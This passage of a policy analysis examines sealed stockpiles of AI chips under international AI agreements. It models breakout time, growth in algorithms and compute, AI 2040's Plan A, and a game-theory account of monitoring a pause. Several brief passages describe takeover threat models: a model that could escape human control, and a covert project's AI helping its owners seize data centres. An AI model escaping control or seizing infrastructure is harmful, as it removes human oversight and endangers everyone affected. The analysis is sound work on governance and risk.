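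The benefit of a new algorithm depends on how large a training run the stored chips can complete. The owner of 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, and so can use a method that starts to help at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, somebody with 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (or two under the faster 8-bit assumptions of Scher and colleagues), and would miss much of the gain from better algorithms. Neither could use a future method that helps only at 10²⁸ FLOP.

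The question also comes up in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how to exclude gains that depend on larger training runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model. The apparent efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, but part of it exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

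Davidson considers the correction small, because companies probably compare each model with a recent one and their runs do not grow much in between. But the correction compounds for chips that stay sealed for years. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 410, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 98. The correction removes about three-quarters of the estimated gain, though the stock would still have become far more capable.

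### Methods designed for newer chips

Engineers also write software for particular chips, usually the newest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that a lot of optimisation work only keeps utilisation from falling as chips get faster and developers use more of them at once. A company may do excellent engineering and still use the same 40% of its hardware's top speed as the year before. This work doesn't help the owner of a fixed cluster of old chips, but it also doesn't inflate the measured algorithmic gain, because the models still need as many FLOP.

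Other improvements could be hard to move to old chips. Short number formats speed up a Rubin much more than an H100, so developers with Rubins have a stronger reason to design their methods around these formats. Mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data between chips, which favours Rubin's larger groups of fast-linked chips.

These obstacles can usually be overcome. DeepSeek trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, and wrote communication code to suit those links. Software can also speed up a chip long after its launch. FlashAttention-3, released two years after the H100, raised the chip's utilisation during attention, a computationally heavy step of training, from about 35% to as much as 75%.

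How well new methods run on old chips depends partly on the agreement. If it stops the development of new accelerators, as Scher and colleagues propose, researchers will keep designing for existing chips, and the sealed ones will remain compatible. If new generations keep coming, a state may need its own engineers to adapt each method to its old chips. That would slow the gain somewhat but would probably not cancel a factor of 240.

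### Restricting research or publishing it

Algorithmic research needs chips too, because promising ideas often fail on larger models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving it. Their proposal depends on a large cut in this compute substantially slowing progress, and they treat work that needs little compute as negligible.

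The NanoGPT speedrun casts doubt on that second assumption. It uses eight H100s, half the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, and a record run takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the level at which their supervision begins. Yet it helped develop Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, later adopted. Limits on hardware would not have prevented Muon's development, but they might have delayed its adaptation to larger models, since Kimi K2's developers had to modify it to keep it stable in a much larger run.

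Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict large training runs and also directly restrict research into more efficient training. If governments enforced both rules, open publication would mostly stop, and nobody could legally test methods that improve efficiency only above 10²⁴ FLOP. An annual gain of 1 to 1.5 times seems plausible, which would multiply effective compute by at most 8 in five years. The upper end matches the small-scale progress Gundlach and colleagues found, and it allows for some secret work.

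The ban would be weaker against methods that already exist. Companies know techniques they have never published, and a state that stole them or hired the right people could get several years' worth of gain at once. Small experiments are also easy to hide, and AI systems can increasingly do the research themselves. Competitors in the speedrun had credited four records to AI agents by April 2026. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. If he is right, a gain of 1.5 would be too low wherever a government could run capable models without supervision.

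Plan A, the course recommended in *AI 2040*, requires developers to publish their research. Companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves, and the agreement would steer them towards improving models with more compute instead of better algorithms. But anyone with sealed chips could read the published research too. The discussion that Nesov joined began with this worry. backslashN argued that publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use the methods, but that, judging by Kaplan's figures, a dangerous cluster could be smaller than Plan A assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody yet knows.

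A reasonable guess is that algorithmic gains under Plan A would be about threefold a year, half the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, because developers would put less effort into algorithms and some of what they learned would not transfer. A new network design can be passed on in full through a paper, but a huge collection of reinforcement-learning tasks or the experience of running a very large cluster cannot. At that rate, 100,000 sealed H100s would be equivalent to roughly 23 million after five years, compared with 729,000 at the top of the range for a research ban.

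## Does it matter whether new chips are still being made?

Whether the owner of a sealed stock of chips falls behind depends mostly on how many new chips its rivals add, since the rivals can use the same better algorithms. In 2026 they were adding so many that a stock with no additions for a year lost more than half its share of the world's computing capacity. But an agreement could change how many chips factories make and who may use them.

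### How fast the world's capacity is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

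These rates describe sales, but a party's share of world capacity depends on the installed stock, which is all the chips sold so far. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. By mid-2026 the rate had slowed to 2.6 times a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. That is close to the growth rate of sales, as expected when most of the stock is recent. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, the latest year accounts for 60% of all chips ever sold.

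Li also measured the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and links as well as speed. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year, largely because of newer chips. A sealed stock therefore loses its share of agent capacity faster than its share of raw computing power.

In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of 20 million. If the total kept growing 2.5 times a year, it passed 30 million in the autumn.

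Five more years at that rate would multiply capacity by 98. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient every year, that capacity would need roughly 240 gigawatts, about half of average electricity use in the United States. Growth will probably slow before then. CNAS found that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production was becoming the tightest in 2026. AI companies say they would expand faster if suppliers could keep up, so a limit on chip factories would slow growth almost immediately.

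### Three possibilities for a sealed stock

Ignoring breakage, a sealed stock's share of world capacity follows from a short formula:

share after t years = starting share ÷ (annual growth of world capacity)ᵗ

If production continues and owners use the new chips openly, and the world stock grows 2.5 times a year, the sealed stock's share of it falls to 40% of its starting value after one year, 16% after two and 1% after five. The share falls more slowly if factories stop expanding. The world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 12 million were sold in the latest year. If factories kept making that many each year, the world stock would quadruple in five years and the sealed share would fall to a quarter of its starting value.

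If production stops, only breakage can reduce the sealed stock's share of world capacity. That share could rise, because chips in use probably fail more often than chips in storage. If 9% of running chips and 0.82% of sealed ones failed each year, a sealed stock that began with 0.5% of world capacity would have about 0.77% after five years.

If production continues and the new chips go into storage too, latent breakout capacity grows. New chips might be stored if factories made them faster than inspectors could approve them for use, or if a government wanted to keep its chip industry alive during a halt. They would also make the stock younger and faster. In 16-bit arithmetic, 25,000 sealed Rubins would add as much capacity as 100,000 sealed H100s.

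The table starts with 100,000 sealed H100s in a world of 20 million H100-equivalents and ignores breakage:

| What happens to production | Sealed stock after 5 years (H100-equivalents) | World total | Sealed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 2.5 times a year, all new chips in open use | 100,000 | 1.95 billion | 0.005% |
| Sales stay at 12 million a year, all new chips in open use | 100,000 | 80 million | 0.13% |
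| Production stops | 100,000 | 20 million | 0.5% |
| Sales stay at 12 million a year, a tenth of new chips sealed | 6.1 million | 80 million | 7.6% |

The share matters to a state with a moving target because it indicates how much computing power rivals could use against it. The first three rows are equivalent for a state with a fixed target, because 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in all three.

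The obsolescence argument holds only if someone keeps making chips and most of the new ones are available to states other than the one that breaks out. If the new chips went mainly to the state with the sealed stock, that state would become more dangerous even as world capacity grew.

### Watching the factories

Scher and colleagues would let production continue under inspection. They think inspection is feasible because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and two or three companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

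Inspectors would start with the plants that make the processors and their fast memory. They would then follow the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers, and also track ASML's machines. Some of the chip plants also make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large amount of fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. New designs might require new tests.

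Only members of the agreement could buy chips, which would reward states for joining and leave outsiders with an ageing stock. Scher and colleagues would still let outsiders rent computing power from members, since inspectors would be watching the machines, but they say members could ban that too.

If inspectors could not track production or prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips. A ban would remove the risk of new chips being diverted, but also the benefits of using them for permitted work. Inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products.

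The main proposal would already come fairly close to halting chip production, since its cap would allow only replacements and modest growth. If "modest" meant 10% a year, a sealed stock would keep 62% of its starting share after five years and 39% after ten. Obsolescence would therefore do little to protect the parties, who would have to rely on guarding the stored chips.

### Plan A keeps building

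The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI together. From the early 2030s they let companies train better models under inspection. They pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

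Plan A's pause limits what AI can do, but factories keep making chips throughout. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, gives the growth rates from the plan's supplement. The world's computing stock multiplies by about five each year from 2030 to 2033, twice as fast as in 2026, and then by roughly 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson calculates that this multiplies capacity by about 100 by 2033 and by another 100 by 2040.

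Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would track so many chips. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers both sides could inspect. Chip factories and their customers would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. He guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power already falls 30% a year.

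Alexander says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% untracked. That 1.5% is a cautious figure. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the median estimate for a competent Chinese effort at about 0.5% of world capacity, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of roughly 300 million when the deal begins.

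Plan A relies on continued production to deal with the missing chips. A hidden stock that made up 0.5% of world capacity in 2030 would make up about 0.005% in 2033 and 0.00005% in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, thinks a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Alexander says such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

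This is also why the plan favors more computing power over better algorithms, because a covert project can use a published method but not chips in a guarded building. The co-author estimates that if half of all progress came from training compute and companies published their research, covert projects could use 38% of total progress. Extra compute would also let companies choose safer methods that need more computation for the same result.

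These estimates are very uncertain. The same co-author sees about a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the open ones or comes close enough to force them to act. The co-author is more worried that the deal will break down or seriously weaken, and a colleague puts the chance of that at about 50% in the first ten years.

### New chips are a danger too

Davidson's objection concerns that second risk. By the 2030s the companies in Plan A would own a huge number of chips, which he calls "dry tinder", and only the agreement would stop them from using the chips to race ahead. He particularly fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. Growth of 100 times would make it 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would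 have taken a year before the deal might take two weeks in 2033. Growth of 10,000 times would make it about 600 times as fast, so it might take less than a day in 2040.

If new chips were still being made, old sealed chips would be a minor concern. A stock of 100,000 H100s would have lost almost all its relative importance, but only because there would be vastly more chips that somebody could use for forbidden work without breaking a seal.

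Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's chips, or destroy its own to stop the other side from seizing them. Davidson doubts governments would go through with it. They would have to act within days and also destroy the chip factories and much of the robot-run economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

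Stored chips become important again at that point. Plan A would let each country keep some computing capacity in "cold storage", where it would survive the destruction. The stashes would be small, and the co-author wants them to reflect the balance of power before the deal. Davidson gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In the data centers in use in 2040, the shares would be 35%, 20% and 45%. If the countries destroyed those data centers, China's computing power would fall from about half that of the United States to a tenth.

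A sealed stock's share of world computing capacity keeps falling only while the newer chips survive. After ten years of growth, the stock might hold a trivial fraction of that capacity, but if the newer chips were destroyed, it might hold nearly all of it within a week. The same would be true of hidden chips. It would therefore be a serious mistake for inspectors to stop guarding old stock because it no longer seemed to matter.

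Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least at first, which would ban new AI chips and chip factories but allow software to improve slowly. Governments could easily start making chips again if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap valuable data centers. The main drawback for controlling old chips is that better software, unlike new hardware, can leak to covert projects. Davidson suggests that companies favour methods that work only at large scale, and design their software and hardware together so that the best programs run badly on other machines. These measures would also make sealed chips less useful.

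In *Plan A*, a list of suggested research, one of the plan's authors would like to see a version that limits AI mainly by limiting computing power, and thinks it would be easier to enforce (Larsen, 2026).

### Plans to stop production

Other writers would also remove much of the existing hardware. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He presents this as a way to avoid choosing between letting dangerous AI spread and having governments monitor everything people do with AI. He thinks removing the hardware would be enough, because AI progress depends on enormous investment in it.

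The AI Futures Project calls shutting down AI development "Plan S", and one of its members said in July that it might even be better than Plan A. Another participant in the discussion preferred either Plan S or "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve. This participant thought such restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Stopping production would also roughly freeze the balance of computing power between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth, counting smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China might reasonably refuse a halt on those terms, or agree only if the United States destroyed more of its stock.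 Plan A instead offers China a growing share.

### Would 100,000 hidden GPUs matter more?

When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A on LessWrong, a critic asked why governments with enough political will for the plan would not dismantle the chip supply chain. The critic suggested that they could destroy much of the existing stock of GPUs, the factories and their equipment, and disperse the engineers so that their knowledge was lost. If the agreement later failed, the critic argued, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement.

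A member of the Plan A team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs would give its owner little advantage in Plan A, but might give a large one in a world without new chips. The team member described a scenario in which talks on restarting AI are still deadlocked in 2040. A covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence could follow within a few years of that. The team had tried to model such cases, and the member did not think the answer was obvious.

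The critic was less afraid, mainly because such a project seemed unlikely to exist. If the United States and China had blown up their own chip factories, they would be genuinely frightened of AI, and no other country seemed able to hide 100,000 GPUs. The critic put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%, expected the other powers to then bomb it, and thought this risk would deter both governments from trying. This was the same participant who expected most GPUs to break after about five years of use.

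Another participant disputed the point about fear. Each country could gain power by building an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for the world, so each would have a reason to cheat. If both thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then have the same reason to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them. The participant replied that this might be so, but that it was a different reason, because honour and transparency affect whether countries respect a limit, whereas fear affects where they set it.

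The critic's other argument was that a successful covert project could do more with its AI under Plan A, because enormous data centers and a robot economy would already exist. The AI could help its owners seize a few percent of those data centers and then run on them. In a world without this infrastructure, the project would need to build robots, factories and more chips, which other countries would notice, unless its AI could create an army in secret without them.

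The team member is right about relative weight. In Plan A, 100,000 H100s would be about one part in 30 million of the world's computing capacity by 2040. In a world that had scrapped most of its chips, they might be the largest cluster. If algorithms were 10 to 100 times better than in 2030, those chips could do as much as 1 to 10 million H100s using 2030 methods. The critic's best reply is that relative weight is only part of the danger, because the owner of a powerful AI also needs something to use it on. That argument is weaker if the AI is useful without much industry, for example in attacking computer networks or designing weapons.

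The participants were discussing chips that nobody else knew about, but most of this also applies to a sealed stock. The main difference is that inspectors know where sealed chips are, so the other parties would probably notice if the owner took them back. The critic's estimate that restarting AI would take 10 to 20 years holds only if no such stock exists. A country that kept 100,000 working H100s could begin a frontier training run as soon as it had reassembled them, without rebuilding any factories. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to destroy stored accelerators if they mean to stop chip production for decades than if production continues.

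## Does breakout time get longer or shorter the longer chips stay sealed?

If the state wants an AI with a particular dangerous ability, breakout time usually gets shorter every year, because better algorithms reduce the training needed. Breakout time gets longer if the state wants to match rivals who keep adding chips, and after a few years it can no longer catch up.

### A fixed target

The training part of breakout time depends on how much computation the run needs and how fast the surviving chips can do it:

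breakout time = reassembly time + training compute needed ÷ throughput of the surviving chips

As an illustration, suppose a state has 100,000 sealed H100s and needs 120 days to reassemble them. It wants a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods known on the day of sealing. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, or about 40% of its top speed, the training time is:

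10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 400 × 10¹² × 86,400) = 289 days

Breakout time on the day of sealing is therefore 409 days, and reassembly accounts for 29% of it.

If the chips stay sealed for three years while algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate guessed earlier for an agreement that requires companies to publish their research, the same model needs only 1/27 of the computation and the run takes about 11 days. Chip failures would add only a few hours at the 0.82% annual rate for Delta's H100s. Breakout time falls to 131 days, and reassembly now accounts for 92% of it.

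For a fixed target, the longer chips stay sealed, the more separation matters as a control relative to limiting the size of the stock. Destroying half the chips on the day of sealing would add 289 days to an immediate breakout but only 11 days to one that began three years later. Doubling the reassembly time would add 120 days in both cases.

The example assumes the state uses only the methods available when it decides to break out. If it also used methods discovered during the 120 days of reassembly, the initial run would take about 201 days instead of 289.

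A state with a very large target may do better to wait for better algorithms. Waiting pays as long as each month of delay shortens the run by more than a month, which is true of any run longer than this:

longest worthwhile run in months = 12 ÷ ln(annual gain)

Epoch AI's nine-month limit for ordinary developers (more exactly, 8.6 months) fits this formula if algorithms improve threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power every year. The owner of a sealed stock gains only from algorithms, so its limit is 12 ÷ ln(3), or 10.9 months. The 289-day run is just short enough to start immediately. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take almost eight years if it started on the day of sealing, but a state that waited two years could then complete it in 11 months. For a run this large, the stock becomes most tempting well after the agreement begins.

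### How long would reassembly take?

The closest evidence for the 120-day figure is how fast companies build new data centers. Finke reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the fastest frontier data center was built in around four months, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months.

Finke uses these figures to decide how much notice a state should have to give before it leaves an agreement. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, and it is starting to build a facility for them. The members need enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Assuming the limit is about what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers have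 compared.

Anyone building a data center needs a site, a power connection, cooling and a hall before installing any chips. The owner of a sealed cluster may still have all of these and lack only switches and cables. With spare parts and trained staff, the owner might reassemble the cluster in a few weeks. But if exporters refused to sell it switches, or if the old site had lost its power connection, reassembly could take longer than the fastest construction project. The owner would also have to test every server after years in storage. The 120 days are therefore a plausible middle case, and an inspector would need to examine the actual equipment to make a better estimate.

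Finke warns that construction times could fall if a smaller data center became large enough for a restricted run. This happens in the fixed-target example, where after three years about 3,700 H100s could complete in 289 days the run that originally needed 100,000 of them. A state in a hurry could reassemble a small part of its stock first and start training while its engineers worked on the rest.

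The notice period could also cancel the whole benefit of separation. If a state could begin reassembly on the day it gave four months' notice, its chips would be ready when the notice expired. Other countries would then have 289 days before the run finished if the state left at the start, but only 11 days if it left after three years. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids this by requiring a departing state to hand over or disable its clusters during the notice period.

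### A moving target

Suppose instead that the state wants to match its rivals' best model. On the day the chips are sealed, training that model also takes 10²⁷ FLOP, but the agreement lets the rivals keep training larger ones. Their hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found about the same rate for the performance of leading clusters.

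After three years the rivals can use 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as much computation in a run of the same length. Their algorithms have also become 27 times as efficient. If the state can use the same methods, it gets the same factor of 27 on its sealed chips, and the two gains cancel out:

training time = 289 days × 15.6 × 27 ÷ 27 ≈ 4,500 days

That is about 12 years, which is too long for anyone to start such a run. The 120 days of reassembly are less than 3% of the total, so separation makes almost no difference, and neither does anything else about the stock.

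| Years sealed | Training time, fixed target | Breakout time, fixed target | Reassembly as a share of it | Training time, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 409 days | 29% | 289 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 216 days | 55% | 2 years |
| 2 | 32 days | 152 days | 79% | 5 years |
| 3 | 11 days | 131 days | 92% | 12 years |
| 5 | 1 day | 121 days | 99% | 77 years |

Even 12 years is optimistic, because the state would only match the frontier as it stood when the run began. To match the frontier on the day the run ended, the state would need enough chips to complete a run at the starting frontier in less than about 147 days. With 100,000 H100s and a starting frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP, it could never catch up, even if it began on the day of sealing with an intact cluster.

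The cancellation holds only if the state learns exactly what its rivals learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a company with little computing power to make better use of it. It can copy innovations from leading companies, train on text that their models produce, or improve its own algorithms and data faster than they do. Only the last could let it overtake them. In the example, the state's algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 7.5 each year, while its rivals' improve by a factor of three, just to keep its training time from growing.

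### Which assumptions change the answer?

For a fixed target, breakout time falls if algorithms improve faster than chips fail. The following table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | Breakout time at the start | Breakout time after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 409 days | 131 days |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 409 days | 121 days |
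| Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | 409 days | 206 days |
| Algorithms do not improve | 409 days | 409 days |
| Algorithms do not improve and 9% of chips fail each year | 409 days | 504 days |
| Half as many chips | 699 days | 141 days |
| No separation | 289 days | 11 days |
| Reassembly takes a year | 654 days | 376 days |
| Target needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the start | 149 days | 121 days |
| Target needs 10²⁸ FLOP at the start | 8.3 years | 227 days |

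Breakout time grows only if progress in algorithms has almost stopped. Even a complete research ban might not achieve that, since the state could use unpublished methods discovered before the ban.

The threefold rate is still the weakest part of the example, because it comes from a period when developers' computing power was growing quickly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied how slower growth might affect the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their model, investment in computing power also leads to better algorithms, so a hardware freeze would slow algorithmic progress too. If so, the fixed-target row for 1.5 times a year might be more realistic than the original example.

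Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the first AI systems able to do all AI research themselves might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on a fixed amount of hardware. It identifies two obstacles that would probably slow progress: the limited number of experiments the chips can run at once and the months it takes to train each new model. It suggests developers may be able to work around both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

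The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway progress, so its results are not evidence against that possibility. The model is probably the better guide to an early halt, when people would still do most of the research. If the agreement began after AI could do the research, AI running on the reassembled chips might develop new methods as well as use old ones, and an estimate based on one training run would miss much of the danger.

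A breakout may also need much less than a full training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on models that predate the agreement. One hundred thousand H100s could reach that limit in about 42 minutes. If a state could get the ability it wanted by improving an old model, reassembly would account for nearly all of its breakout time from the first day.

For a moving target, another formula gives the annual change:

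annual change in training time = rivals' hardware growth × rivals' algorithmic gain ÷ (owner's algorithmic gain × survival rate)

If everyone uses the same algorithms and few chips fail, the answer depends on how fast the rivals' hardware grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, training time reaches 12 years after three years of storage. At 10% a year, which a production cap might allow, it reaches 385 days. If production stops, training time stays at 289 days and the old stock remains as useful for catching up as when it was sealed, so the obsolescence argument fails for this target too.

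If the rivals kept some discoveries secret, the state's algorithms might improve only twofold a year while theirs improved threefold. With hardware growth of 2.5-fold a year, the state's training time after three years would be about 42 years instead of 12. A breakout that takes 12 years is already hopeless, so secrecy matters more when hardware has stopped growing, where it would increase the training time from 289 days to 977.

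### A dangerous ability or a rival's lead

A fixed target is appropriate if the concern is that an AI might cause a catastrophe regardless of what other AIs exist. A model that could help a small group create a pandemic, or that could escape human control, would be just as dangerous if it had been trained on ten-year-old chips. If the concern is that a rival will gain a military or economic lead, a moving target is more appropriate, because a lead depends on what others have. A state may want to guard against both dangers, and controls that address one may do little about the other.

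Scher and colleagues mainly worry about models gaining dangerous abilities. They would prefer to restrict models by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they restrict training compute instead. They chose limits that seemed safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and the agreement's technical body could change them as it learned more. Lowering the limits would update the rules to account for better algorithms, but it would not change how quickly a government with 100,000 sealed H100s could train a dangerous model once it had decided to ignore the limits.

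*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a target of 10²⁷ FLOP would shrink to 10²⁴ FLOP after about 6.3 years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, could then reach it in two to five years, depending on the number format. A large sealed stock would still be much faster, but guarding it would no longer be enough to prevent such a training run.

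One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A feared a more sudden change, in which researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make this much less likely. If that is right, large sealed stocks would stay important for longer, because somebody with only a few chips could not use most of the new methods.

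If an agreement stops frontier development and everybody complies, the best existing model stays the same. A state that fears a rival's lead then only has to beat that model, at least until others discover what it is doing and start training again. The 12-year estimate applies if the agreement lets others keep advancing, or if it collapses and they can immediately use far more chips than the state has.

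The earlier argument about 100,000 hidden GPUs relies on the same distinction. Their owner's target would keep changing under Plan A, but would stay nearly fixed if governments had dismantled the chip industry.

### Why Gan thinks an agreement has a clock

A November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which a rival is trying to catch up to a fixed target. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower may then cheat by secretly resuming development, and the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up.

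The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through what economists call diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them:

follower's speed = own research + 10.6% of the gap per month

At first the gap is wide and diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, and the last part depends mostly on the follower's own, much slower research. If that research proceeded at a constant speed, the time needed to catch up would be:

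catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. This is why a follower six months behind can take about 12 months to catch up.

In the full model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries keep their promises. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. A follower that cheats after one year starts from the same position as on the first day, but its own research is twice as fast, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6. If it waits two years before cheating, the time falls to 5.7 months.

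An inspector who looked only at the two countries' best models would see no change, but the time the leader has to discover the cheating and act on it (the response window) would have shrunk by more than half. A rule requiring detection within ten months would be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each outcome has a payoff, the same for both countries:

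- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances without an answer from the other
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances

The payoffs are based on the assumptions that survival is worth 1, sole strategic control is worth another 4, and each country expects half of that control in a contested race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

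Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The chance that the cheater escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets only the payoff of a race. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

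3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m × w ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors need a discovery rate of about 0.032 a month, which gives them a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if caught. However, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, so this discovery rate would not reassure anyone who cared mainly about preventing one.

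Monitoring also costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. This limits m to 0.0556. Combining the two conditions gives the shortest window that the agreement can survive:

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time passes 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries:

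| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

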